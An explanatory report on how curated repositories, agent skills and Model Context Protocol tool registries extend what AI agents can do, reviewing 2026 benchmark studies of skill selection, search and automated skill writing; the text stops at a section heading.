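# How curated repositories of knowledge and tools expand what AI agents can do

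## What repositories give an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues until the task ends. A repository is any maintained collection of code, tools, instructions or data that others can search and reuse. Programmers, scientists and public agencies built many of the large repositories for other people, often long before agents existed. Agents can now search and read these collections and run the code and tools in them, which lets them do things their models could not do alone. Much of this is routine and useful, but some of it, in computer security and biology, is worrying enough that people have proposed safeguards for the repositories themselves.

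### Listing the days a river flooded

As a harmless example, suppose someone asks an agent on which days in April 2026 the Muskegon River flooded at Evart, Michigan. The river certainly rose that month. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that gauges American rivers, sent technicians out, and USGS (2026) published a photograph of one servicing the flooded gauge at Evart.

A language model by itself can do little here. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a model can learn only from its training data, which may be out of date, and that on its own it can only output text. If training stopped before April 2026, the model has no readings for that month, so it can only explain what a flood is or guess.

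Turning the model into an agent does not necessarily give it the data it needs. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and loads its skills. It also needs tools, which are functions or programs it can call to get a result or change something outside the model. An agent whose only tool runs Python code can calculate, but it still has no river levels to use in its calculations.

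A public data source fills that gap. USGS gauges record the water level about every 15 minutes, and the agency publishes the readings in formats it describes as "tailored for programmers and applications" (USGS, 2026). The agent can request April's readings if it has the station's eight-digit number and the code for the right quantity. Water level and discharge (the volume flowing past) have different codes, and a request with the wrong code returns a well-formatted table of the wrong quantity.

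A repository can also give an agent a code library. USGS maintains `dataretrieval`, a Python package that fetches a station's readings with one function call and returns them as a table. A capable agent could write the equivalent code itself, but that would take more work and create more chances for bugs.

The agent still needs a written procedure for deciding what counts as a flood. The current format for such procedures is a skill, which is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when needed. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, show three skills written for a task of this kind. One explains how to download water levels. Another, listed in Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench nws-flood-thresholds*, covers the National Weather Service's official flood stages, the levels at which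 rivers overflowing their banks begin to cause damage. The third has code for counting the flood days.

The useful parts of these files are small and specific. Playbooks' *USGS Data Download Guide* notes that many gauges have no daily figures for water level, so a request for daily values can come back empty. The user should then fetch the 15-minute readings instead. Playbooks' *flood-detection* uses each day's highest level because an average can hide a short peak. For example, if a river with a flood stage of 10 feet stands at 9 feet for 21 hours and at 11 feet for three, its daily average is 9.25 feet. An agent working from averages would leave that day off its list of floods, with no visible sign of the error in its answer.

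In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the procedure matters by running agents on the same tasks with and without skills. On the flood task, skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a statistical method for estimating how rare a flood is, but Liu and colleagues and the public listings show a plain comparison with official thresholds. The *SkillsBench* write-up may describe a different version of the task. The score is still informative, but the discrepancy puts the explanation in doubt.

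### Something to run, instructions to follow, facts to look up

In the flood task, the agent has code to run (the `dataretrieval` package), an instruction to follow (the rule about daily maximums), and facts to look up (the readings, station numbers and flood stages). These kinds of help are worth distinguishing because they fail differently. A broken function usually produces an error message, while a bad instruction or an outdated threshold leads the agent to give a wrong answer confidently.

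Packages often combine tools, reference material and skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through it. The *usgs-mcp* server on PyPI has ten tools for river data. Another server, listed on Glama, bundles tools with a reference list of measurement codes and a written skill that covers traps such as mistaking discontinued gauges for live ones. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tools as providing the interface, MCP as standardising access to it, and skills as holding the know-how for using it well.

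Instructions can also narrow what an agent does. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a system for flood forecasting, each skill lists the tools the agent may call and the form its output must take, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. In the first step of the workflow, the agent must compare the new event with similar past floods, then stop so a human can review its judgement.

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug, a protein it acts on and a disease. An agent could use one to find which gauges lie downstream of Evart. A table of water levels doesn't contain that information, but a graph could link each gauge to its stretch of river, and each stretch to the next one downstream. The Hydro-Network Linked Data Index, which USGS offers to web developers, similarly lets software follow the river network from point to point without having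 to work out the geography.

Repositories also help in a fourth way, as training data for models, which lets an agent benefit from their contents without looking anything up. A model trained on plenty of public code can probably write a passable `dataretrieval` call from memory. Li and colleagues found that skills added least in mathematics and software engineering, which they attribute to how well training data and existing tools already cover those fields. Training can also produce new tools. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, on the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited such structures since 1971. An agent that calls AlphaFold therefore benefits from that archive without searching it.

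Developers can even train a single skill into a model as an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Li (2026) notes in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of skill libraries, that nobody can read such a skill as text, edit it without retraining, or move it to a different model. Deleting the original data also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### How an agent finds and loads what it needs

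An agent cannot read a whole repository before starting work. Whatever the model uses has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and irrelevant text there makes its choices worse. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* estimates that tool definitions from five common workplace services take up about 55,000 tokens (fragments of words) before any work begins. It also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available.

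The remedy is to keep most tool definitions out of the context until the agent needs them. The agent starts with a search tool and perhaps a handful of others. When it needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions in the catalogue, using either a text pattern or an ordinary-language query. The search returns up to five matching tools by default, and only their definitions enter the context so that the agent can call them.

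Skills load in stages for the same reason. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant, the agent opens its main file, SKILL.md, and then any other files the task requires. It can run a script from the skill's folder without reading it, which saves space and gives more repeatable results than having the model work through the steps in text.

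All this assumes that the right skill is already installed. If it isn't, a person or the agent itself has to find it in a registry, a repository that lists tools or skills with names and descriptions. Playbooks and Open Skill Index list the flood skills, and ClawHub lists *flood-risk-analysis-flood-detection*. Each registry provides a short command for installing a copy.

Skills are harder to find in a large registry. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 real skills and gave agents a keyword search, a semantic search (which matches meaning rather than exact words) and a combination of the two. Agents that could inspect the results and rephrase their queries found more of the right skills than a single semantic query did, but they often left useful skills unopened. A skill's description therefore matters a great deal, since the agent sees that sentence or two from the publisher before anything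 else.

### What curation adds, and for whom

A curated repository differs from a shared folder in that people, or at least a process, select, test, document and maintain its contents. Shen and colleagues automated much of this work. Their system turned 394 scientific resources, including code, databases and papers, into 286 skills. It ran every candidate, tried it on synthetic data, and repaired or dropped whatever failed. It also merged or discarded skills that duplicated existing ones. The researchers treat passing these tests as a screening step only, since a skill can run without errors and still not help anyone do science.

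Documentation often records lessons that took someone hours to learn. For example, an agent that loads the note about empty daily values avoids a mistake that a person presumably made first.

Upkeep is the easiest part to overlook, and the flood skill will soon need it. *WaterServices APIs will be decommissioned early 2027* (Mahoney, 2026) announces that USGS is retiring its old data service and that code using the `nwis` module of `dataretrieval` must move to a newer one. The download skill lists `nwis` as the recommended choice. Loading the module now triggers a warning (USGS, *Source code for dataretrieval.nwis*), and USGS has planned slowdowns and two outages to alert automated users before the final shutdown in February 2027. An agent might notice the warning and switch modules, but the skill as listed will stop working, and every copy in every registry needs its own correction. Li finds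 that people write many skill libraries once and seldom revise them.

Most of the people who did this work had human users in mind. Agents still benefit, because an explanation clear enough for a newcomer is usually clear enough for a model, and because public funding or volunteer work has already gone into making the material good. But some of the material suits agents poorly. CIRES's *What time of year do floods happen?* (2020), a school handout from an environmental research institute in Colorado, takes pupils through USGS flood data by having them click on their state, hover over circles and press Control-A. An agent working through code has no use for most of those instructions. The handout also starts from a USGS site that the agency scheduled for closure by the end of 2025, so it may no longer work for pupils. According to Shen and colleagues, much scientific know-how is also scattered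 across notebooks, scripts and papers in forms that agents cannot readily use.

Serving a human audience also limits what a curator can do about agents. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the old USGS services handled more than 1.6 billion requests from almost 3.5 million internet addresses, according to a count accompanying Mahoney's notice. USGS staff set out to publish river levels, and their job never included judging what software might do with them. They also could not block agents from such a service without a way to tell them from other users.

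### From Toolformer to skills

In February 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta introduced Toolformer, a model that learned when to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It generated its own practice examples and trained on the calls that made the following text easier to predict. The next month, HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to read the descriptions of models on Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, pick suitable ones and combine their outputs. This required no extra training. Gorilla, a model released in May, was trained on the documentation of machine-learning interfaces, and in July ToolLLM extended the approach to more than 16,000 real web services.

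OpenAI brought the idea to the public in March 2023, when it announced ChatGPT plugins. The first came from a dozen outside organisations, including Expedia and Wolfram. Each plugin had a manifest, a small file with one name and description for people and another for the model. OpenAI warned at the time that plugins could increase "the capabilities of bad actors".

Toolformer, Gorilla and ToolLLM put some of the knowledge of how to use tools into a model's weights. ChatGPT plugins put it in the text the model reads during a conversation, so a new tool could work without retraining. In November 2024, Anthropic released MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, and public registries of MCP servers then grew quickly. Anthropic released Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. ChatGPT users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation,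 whereas an agent today can search thousands of entries itself and load what it finds partway through a task.

### What the cases have to settle

The simplest measure of what a repository adds is the gain, an agent's score with the repository minus its score without it. Even in the flood task, it is hard to tell which part of the repository produced the gain. The test that produced the jump to 68.5% supplied the skills as a bundle, so it cannot separate the effect of the address of the official thresholds from the effect of the rule about daily maximums. Separating them requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much the result depended on it.

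When help from a repository contributes to harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Suppose the agent's list of flood days is wrong and an insurer relies on it. USGS supplied the readings, volunteers may have written the skill, a registry relisted it, an AI company built the model, and a user accepted the answer. Several of them never dealt with one another, and some did not know that agents were using their work.

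A curator can try to control how a repository is used by deleting an entry, checking who is asking, or withholding the riskiest material. Deleting an entry does little about copies in other registries and has no effect on models already trained on it. Withholding material also keeps it from the people for whom the curator built the collection. They lose the most when the material is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

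## Written skills: what they add when hand-picked and when found by search

Written skills are among the easiest parts of a repository to test, because a researcher can remove the skill folders and run the agent again. Several teams did this in 2026 and found that agents improved a lot when a person had picked the right skills for them, but much less when they had to find skills in a large public collection.

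### Inside a skill folder

A skill requires only one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a short header for the name and description. Scripts and reference files are optional. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430 public skills and found that about 60% contained only a SKILL.md file. The median file was roughly 1,200 tokens long, or a page or two of text.

The model decides whether to open a skill, but the harness limits which skills are available to it. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness determines which directories to scan for skills, how to present the descriptions and how many of them fit in the context. Google's harness, Gemini CLI, also requires the model to call a separate tool to activate a skill.

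A good skill can therefore fail to help, because the model may miss its description, choose a similar-looking skill, or open the right one and not follow it. Dong and colleagues treat results with hand-picked skills as an upper bound, since a person has already identified the relevant knowledge. Their benchmark will compare hand-picked skills with an installed library across four harnesses, but by November 2026 they had published only the design.

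### SkillsBench: the right skills, already installed

SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues first published in February 2026, is the best-known test of hand-picked skills. Contributors from universities and companies proposed 322 tasks, and the evaluation uses 84 of them. They range from filling in a California small-claims form to finding the orbital period of a planet in telescope data. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment with the data the agent needs. A fixed test script marks the result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds.

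The researchers tested seven pairs of model and harness: four Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, two Gemini models in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each pair attempted every task five times without skills and five times with the skills people supplied for that task. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to notice them itself. In a third condition, the agent had to write its own skills before starting.

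The mean pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6% with the human-supplied skills. All seven pairs improved, by 13.6 to 23.3 percentage points. The results varied far more across domains than across pairs.

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2 | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | 20.8% | 44.0% | 23.2 |
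| Natural science | 12 | 23.1% | 44.9% | 21.9 |
| Energy | 3 | 29.5% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Office work | 14 | 24.7% | 42.5% | 17.8 |
| Finance | 8 | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
| Media production | 11 | 23.8% | 37.6% | 13.9 |
| Robotics | 5 | 20.0% | 27.0% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

The healthcare gain at the top of this table, 51.9 points, comes from only two tasks, one on converting laboratory results to common units and one on protein levels in cancer cells, so it is weak evidence about medicine in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, also warns that the domains may differ in how strict their test scripts are and how well their skills are written. The software figure comes from 16 tasks, but agents did much worse with skills on two of them. Without those two, the domain's gain would have been about nine points.

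The worse of the two results was on a task that required the agent to merge the product categories of Amazon, Facebook and Google into one scheme. Skills cut the pass rate on that task by 39.3 percentage points. They lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the skills gave conflicting guidance or complicated work that the models already did well.

A later version of the benchmark has 87 tasks and 18 pairs, with newer models. The average gain hardly changed, with the pass rate rising 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The number of tasks that got worse fell to 13, and none lost more than 7.4 points, which is four fewer passes out of the 54 runs per task in each condition. At least two of the 13 tasks lost only one pass, so some of them probably got worse by chance.

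Other losses do seem to come from the skills. Li and colleagues read runs of a cruise-control task and found that the skill led agents towards an elaborate optimisation method when a simpler controller would have passed. In other tasks, the skill replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, or led it to use software it could not debug. The researchers suggest that a skill should specify when it does not apply and include a simpler fallback.

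In the February results, tasks that came with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, while tasks with four or more gained 5.9. They attribute the smaller gain to overload and conflicting advice. That may be right, but the two groups contain different tasks, and those that need four skills may be harder to help with. A proper test would give the same task different numbers of skills.

### Normalised gain

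A gain in percentage points is hard to compare across agents that start from different scores. An agent that already passes 90% of its tasks cannot gain more than 10 points, however good the skills are. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, a measure they took from Richard Hake's 1998 comparison of physics courses. It divides the gain by the most the agent could have gained:

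normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of tasks without skills and 45.3% with them. The gain was 23.3 points out of a possible 78.0, so skills removed about 29.9% of its failures.

Li and colleagues point out a flaw in this measure. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 0.5, and so does one that goes from 10% to 55%, even though the first improved by only five points and the second by 45. Losses are distorted even more. A fall from 90% to 85% counts as −0.5, but a fall from 10% to 5% counts as only about −0.06. The normalised gain is best read alongside the plain gain, and the researchers publish both.

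### Do the skills give away the answers?

Liu and colleagues think SkillsBench is too easy a test of skills because people tailored the skills so closely to the tasks that some sets almost spell out the solution. They give the example of the flood task, where an agent that follows the three skills in order has nearly finished.

Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their rules require a skill to serve a whole class of problems and forbid it to contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve the task. An automated check looks for violations, human reviewers then check again, and tasks that fail are excluded. In the later version, they add that contributors took their skills from public repositories or earlier professional work rather than writing them for the benchmark.

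The two positions can be reconciled. The flood skills would work for any river gauge in the country that has an official flood stage, so they meet the rule about serving a class of problems, but they also cover every step of this particular task. A leakage check can detect a skill that contains the answer, but not one that fits the task suspiciously well.

The benchmark's admission rules also encouraged a close fit. Reviewers wanted tasks that were much easier with skills, and they rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That is a sensible way to build a sensitive test, but it means the average gain of 16 points describes tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. The researchers' study of the ten tasks with the largest gains also suggests a close fit, since the useful content included the exact file format that the test script inspects and the mathematical property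 it checks.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect when they reran the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, getting a gain of 15.8 points, compared with 13.9 for the same pair in the original. But their criticism makes it uncertain how much of the gain would remain in ordinary use, where nobody has matched the skills to the task.

### What happens when the agent has to search

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each, and made the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

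The researchers first told the agent to load all the hand-picked skills, and it passed 55.4% of the time. When they let the agent decide which skills to open, its pass rate dropped to 51.2%. It opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and the full set in only 49%. When they then added irrelevant skills so that the agent had five to choose from, its pass rate fell to 43.5%, and it opened the full hand-picked set in just 31% of runs.

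By this point, the score had dropped by almost 12 points, even though the agent had not searched for anything and the right skills were still installed. The agent failed to select them, which the researchers attribute to how little information the skills' names and descriptions contain.

Next, the agent had to search the 34,198 public skills, with the hand-picked ones mixed in, and its score fell to 40.1%. The best search method found about two-thirds of the hand-picked skills in its top five results. Keyword matching alone found about a quarter, probably because people describe the same job in different words. So the agent sometimes never saw the skill it needed, and when it did, it still had to recognise it.

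Finally, they removed the hand-picked skills from the collection, so the agent had to adapt public, general-purpose skills that only partly covered its task. It opened a skill in just 16% of runs and passed 38.4% of all runs, compared with 35.4% without skills. That three-point gain is about eight extra passes in 252 runs, which could easily be luck. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly below their no-skill results in this condition, perhaps because they wasted effort on instructions that did not fit.

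About 70% of the fall from 55.4% to 38.4% came from selection. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, because an agent that already ignores most of its skills loses little more when they are removed. Opening more skills does not fully solve the problem. Kimi opened at least one hand-picked skill in 86% of runs, and telling it to load them all did not improve its score.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their larger set of results that finding the right skill is usually not the main obstacle for agents, since many runs open a skill and still fail. But nearly all the skills available to their agents were relevant to the task, which made selection easier. Even so, the share of runs that opened a task's skills ranged from 46% to 99% across the 18 pairs. Their conclusion holds for a small, well-chosen set of skills, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it fails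 when the set also contains many irrelevant ones.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and public collections helped there too. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 61.4% when it could search the public skills. Because these tasks were not designed or selected with skills in mind, this modest gain may be closer to what a typical user would see.

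### SkillCorpus: cleaning up the public supply

One response to a messy collection is to clean it, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did in *SkillCorpus*. They gathered about 821,000 skill files from 62 sources, including code repositories, marketplaces and enthusiasts' lists. They cut these to 96,401, mostly by discarding unparseable files and duplicate skills. They also removed smaller numbers of unsafe skills and skills without a licence that allows free reuse.

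The collection is curated only to a limited degree. A language model scored each skill for usefulness, robustness and safety, but the team set no minimum overall score, so a mediocre skill could stay if it was readable, original, safe and properly licensed. The scores mostly help to rank search results and decide which of two near-copies to keep. The model judged only the text of each skill, without running any code, and nobody compared its scores with those of human experts.

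The team put as much work into matching skills to tasks. A small model trained on the collection finds candidates, and a second one reorders them. A larger language model then reads each remaining candidate in full and passes on at most two, or none if nothing fits. The working agent therefore never has to guess which skills to use from one-line descriptions, the step where Claude lost most of its points in Liu and colleagues' study.

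Wang and colleagues tested the whole system in July 2026 with two Qwen models, each in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Raven. On SkillsBench, the system added 7.5 points on average (standard error 2.3). The agents started from only about 10%, so the relative improvement was large. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 8.0 points, from 39.1% to 47.1%, though this was only seven more tasks solved in a single run of the benchmark.

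The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, at 1.5 points on GDPval, OpenAI's set of real-world professional tasks, and 2.8 points on QwenClawBench, which draws on what users ask agents to do. Agents already scored between 65% and 84% on these without skills, so they had less room to improve. Language models did some or all of the grading, which adds noise, but both gains were at least about three times their standard error.

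Wang and colleagues credit their system's advantage over Liu and colleagues' search to the filters that remove poor skills, but their own ablation suggests that filtering is only part of the explanation. On their strongest pair, a Qwen model in Raven, the full system scored 22.6%, against 9.2% without skills. The score was 14.9% when they replaced the cleaned collection with the raw 821,000 files, and 13.8% when they kept the cleaned collection but used standard search models. Each change meant seven or eight fewer tasks solved in a single run, so cleaning and matching both seem to matter. But even with the raw files, the system scored 5.7 points higher than with no skills, so something besides cleaning must be helping. The model that reads candidates in full is a likely reason, although the ablation never removed it.

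#### Limits of coverage and harness

Search can only find skills that someone has written. The team grouped tasks by how well the best available skill matched them, as scored by the search model. Agents gained 2.2 points in the group with the weakest matches and 25.1 in the group with the strongest. The match score had almost no relation to how hard a task was without skills, so the difference is probably not just due to some tasks having more room for improvement. On the strongest pair, the gain in mathematics and finance was about zero. Publicly available skills lean towards software and data work.

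The harness also limited how much the skills helped. Raven and OpenClaw received the same skills for each task, yet with the larger Qwen model Raven gained 13.4 points and OpenClaw 5.8. In tasks that only Raven passed, the team found that OpenClaw tended to write a script and stop without running it, while Raven ran the script, checked the result and fixed what was wrong. The team offers this as a reading of some cases, not a proven cause, but it makes sense because an agent that stops before it has an answer has little use for instructions on checking one.

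SkillsBench has similar evidence from stronger models. Without skills, the harness made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With the same hand-picked skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Li and colleagues found a similar gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

SkillCorpus may also include skills hand-picked for SkillsBench, in which case part of the 7.5-point gain would come from them. Public registries list copies of SkillsBench's own skills, including those for the flood task, and Wang and colleagues crawled many such sources in the second quarter of 2026, after SkillsBench had come out. They did not check their collection for skills tailored to the benchmark's tasks. The gains on the other two benchmarks are less open to this objection, but they are also smaller.

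### Can models write their own skills?

Models can be asked to write skills that the public supply lacks, but the first results were discouraging. In the third condition of the original SkillsBench experiment, five of the seven pairs wrote one to five skills before attempting the task with them. On average, they scored 1.3 points lower than with no skills. Many of the skills were too vague to use. For instance, one might advise the agent to process the data with pandas, a common Python library, without specifying which functions to call. Li and colleagues concluded that effective skills need human expertise that models cannot reliably produce.

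In their later version, one agent wrote the skills using Anthropic's official guide to writing skills, which is itself a skill, and a fresh agent then tried the task. All three pairs tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with the machine-written skills than with no skills. Human-supplied skills raised the same pairs' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The individual runs are less clear-cut than the gap suggests. In ten of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues inspected, the agent never opened the machine-written skills, so bad writing cannot explain those results. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. One skill did cause a failure by specifying that a 3D model's measurements were in millimetres, which changed the object's calculated mass by a factor of 1,000, though the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test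 to accept the millimetre reading as well.

One machine-written skill did very well because it listed the specific page elements that the test would check. The agent had written it in the same environment where the test would take place. Li and colleagues' leakage rules would have excluded a human-written skill like that.

In both experiments, the models wrote from memory and the task files. They did better when they had other material to work from. Liu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the skills it had found, try the task, judge its attempt, and rewrite the skills before starting again. When the collection included the hand-picked skills, this raised its score from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it scored with those skills already installed. It also opened skills in 72% of runs, up from 44%, perhaps because the new descriptions fitted the task.

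Some of that improvement could have come from the practice attempt rather than the rewriting. But when the collection lacked the hand-picked skills, the score after the same procedure, including practice, was 37.9%, slightly lower than before. The agent could combine and improve useful skills but could not make up for missing ones.

#### SkillAlchemy

*SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than SkillCorpus, tested the importance of source material more directly. It ran the official skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on the SkillsBench tasks with and without web access. Skills written without web access lowered agents' scores by 1.4 points compared with using no skills, much like the original SkillsBench result, while skills written with it raised scores by 5.5 points. The tools and tasks were the same both times, so the difference came from information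 that the models had not reliably absorbed in training.

Even with web access, the better of the two tools was still far behind human-written skills. The researchers argue that online sources are full of details that suit one case but mislead in another, such as a fixed file path or someone's favourite software. SkillAlchemy, which they published in August, is designed to separate general advice from these details.

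The system first looks for requirements that the request leaves out. If someone asks for a skill for planning a seven-day family trip to Europe, the system treats the length, the type of traveller and the destination as variables. It then researches pairs of cases that differ in one of them, such as a family and a solo traveller going to the same place. If the sources give different steps for the two, the skill needs to ask who is travelling.

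The system then groups its findings by the decision they relate to. It turns a procedure into a general instruction only if nothing contradicts it under the same conditions and sources either support it in different situations or say explicitly that it applies broadly. If a procedure has support in only one situation, the system keeps it in the skill as an example, with its context. It drops the rest, then writes the SKILL.md file and any supporting documents.

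The team compared skills on all 87 SkillsBench tasks, with five runs of each task on four pairs of model and harness. Agents passed 35.9% of runs without skills, 54.4% with the human-written skills and 55.8% with SkillAlchemy's. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two overlap heavily (52.0–56.7% and 53.5–58.1%) and are probably too narrow, because they treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. SkillAlchemy's skills did better than the human-written ones on three of the four pairs and worse on the fourth. Overall, they matched the human-written skills, but the evidence is too weak to say they were better.

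Other automated systems also helped, but less. OpenSkill, which searches the web and tests its drafts on practice tasks that it invents, reached 46.0%. MUSE-Autoskill, which draws lessons from earlier attempts at tasks, reached 47.2%. So models can write useful skills, at least for tasks like these. The skills they write from memory are poor, but they can write decent ones when they work from evidence, much of which is documentation and code that people wrote.

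The extra checking seems to account for part of SkillAlchemy's lead. In an ablation on three domains, Wang and colleagues removed, one at a time, the search for missing requirements, the structured findings, the rule for admitting procedures, and the guide to laying out the skill. Each removal lowered the score in every domain, by 5.0 to 15.7 points. In a separate test, they added a document with contradictory advice to the sources for four tasks. The four competing systems copied the bad advice into 9 of their 16 skills, and SkillAlchemy copied it into none of its four. The test was small, but such contradictions are common in public sources.

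One comparison also bears on Liu and colleagues' criticism that SkillsBench's human-written skills fit their tasks too closely. The team took the skills for a task that converts a 3D scene from one file format to another, and reused them unchanged on two variations. On the harder variation, agents passed one run in five with the human-written skill, three in five with no skill, and four in five with SkillAlchemy's. Five runs on one task prove very little, but the result is what the criticism would predict.

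All this research makes SkillAlchemy slower than the official tools. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, it took about 23 minutes to produce the skills for a task, while the official tools took under seven. SkillsBench's own skills are also public, so a web search could find them, and unless the system excludes them, the comparison with human authors is unfair.

Human-written skills kept a clear lead in one domain, media production. SkillAlchemy's skills for those tasks got the overall procedure right but more often left out the exact settings needed at error-prone steps.

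## Public tool registries built on the Model Context Protocol

An agent with a skill for planning train journeys still needs a tool to look up the timetable or buy the ticket. MCP servers provide such tools, and public marketplaces now hold hundreds of thousands of listings for them. Many of the listings are duplicates, abandoned projects or services that no longer respond, so the number of listings is a poor guide to what agents can do.

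### From a description to a call

An MCP server can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. A client inside the agent's harness connects to it and sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification gives a weather tool as an example. The tool's definition has a name (`get_weather`), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, which sets out the information the tool needs (a city name or zip code).

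The harness puts these definitions into the model's context. If the user asks whether it is raining in Leeds, the model has to infer from the description that this tool would help. It then writes a call with the tool's name and the argument "Leeds", which the client sends to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code, perhaps fetching the weather from a forecasting service, and returns the result. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. As with skills, the model has to choose by the publisher's description, normally without access to the tool's code.

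A new version of the Model Context Protocol, announced on the protocol's blog in July 2026, simplifies this exchange. Previously, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and could then keep a session open. Each request now includes that information, so any copy of a busy server can answer it. A tool that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return a short reference, which the model passes back in its next call.

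### What a registry adds

An agent can list the tools on a server only if it already knows where the server is. The Model Context Protocol project launched the official MCP Registry in September 2025 to make servers easier to find. Each entry describes a server and gives the package to install or the web address to connect to. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry uses internet domain records to verify publishers' names, and other software can search it through an interface. Anyone can build a compatible registry. Some commercial marketplaces, such as Smithery, also host the servers they list.

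The official registry lists servers but not the tools they offer. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected everything in the registry in August 2026, a total of 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers. None contained a tool definition, because the format has no field for one. An agent might learn from the registry that a server handles email, but it has to connect before it can be sure whether the server sends messages or only reads them. The operator can also change the tools later without updating the registry entry, which makes the registry harder to moderate.

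### Why listings overstate what agents can do

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao et al., 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six markets in mid-2025 and found that only 8,401 were valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). It excluded empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates and abandoned work. Only 26% of the servers on one market, MCP Market, were valid.

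Even the lower figure may be too high. The filter was based on a project's files and history, which cannot show that a server works. It was also supposed to exclude projects with no updates for a year, yet Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the servers they counted as valid had been inactive for longer than that.

The largest count so far comes from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They found 414,733 listings in 17 marketplaces, which they narrowed to 124,267 distinct projects with usable code. They extracted about 1.33 million tool definitions from that code and were able to group 953,172 of the tools into 58,915 capabilities.

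One of these capabilities is sending an email through Gmail, which 18 tools from different servers can do. A nineteenth would not give agents a new ability, so the number of capabilities is a better measure of what the ecosystem offers than the number of tools. The capability count is approximate, because a language model designed the categories and a check of 200 tools found 13% in the wrong one. An extra tool might still be useful as a replacement if another stopped working, and about a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool and so no replacement.

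Duplicate tools are hard to spot from their descriptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and found no near-identical tool descriptions by different authors. A sample that small would contain few tools that do the same job, but Tang and colleagues' Gmail tools also go by many different names. Afsar also found that publishers had left out the optional safety annotations on 58.8% of the tools in the random sample, compared with 41.5% in a curated one.

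A listed server may also fail to respond. By 24 October 2026 the official registry had grown to 49,562 records, roughly double its size in August. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, picked 1,000 of its remote servers at random and tried to connect to each without logging in. That day 626 gave a usable reply, 292 required a login, 40 were unreachable and 42 failed in some other way. A month later, 119 of the same addresses were unreachable.

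A server that reads someone's email should require a login, but login requirements prevent public surveys from examining much of what these servers do. Among the servers that gave a usable reply in November, 73% still responded only to the old handshake, so developers whose agents need to reach most servers have to support both versions.

An earlier test in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) was much less successful, reaching only 76 of 179 addresses (42.5%) from the official registry and Smithery. The sample deliberately mixed popular and obscure servers, so this figure isn't an estimate for either registry as a whole.

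### The UK study of 177,436 tools

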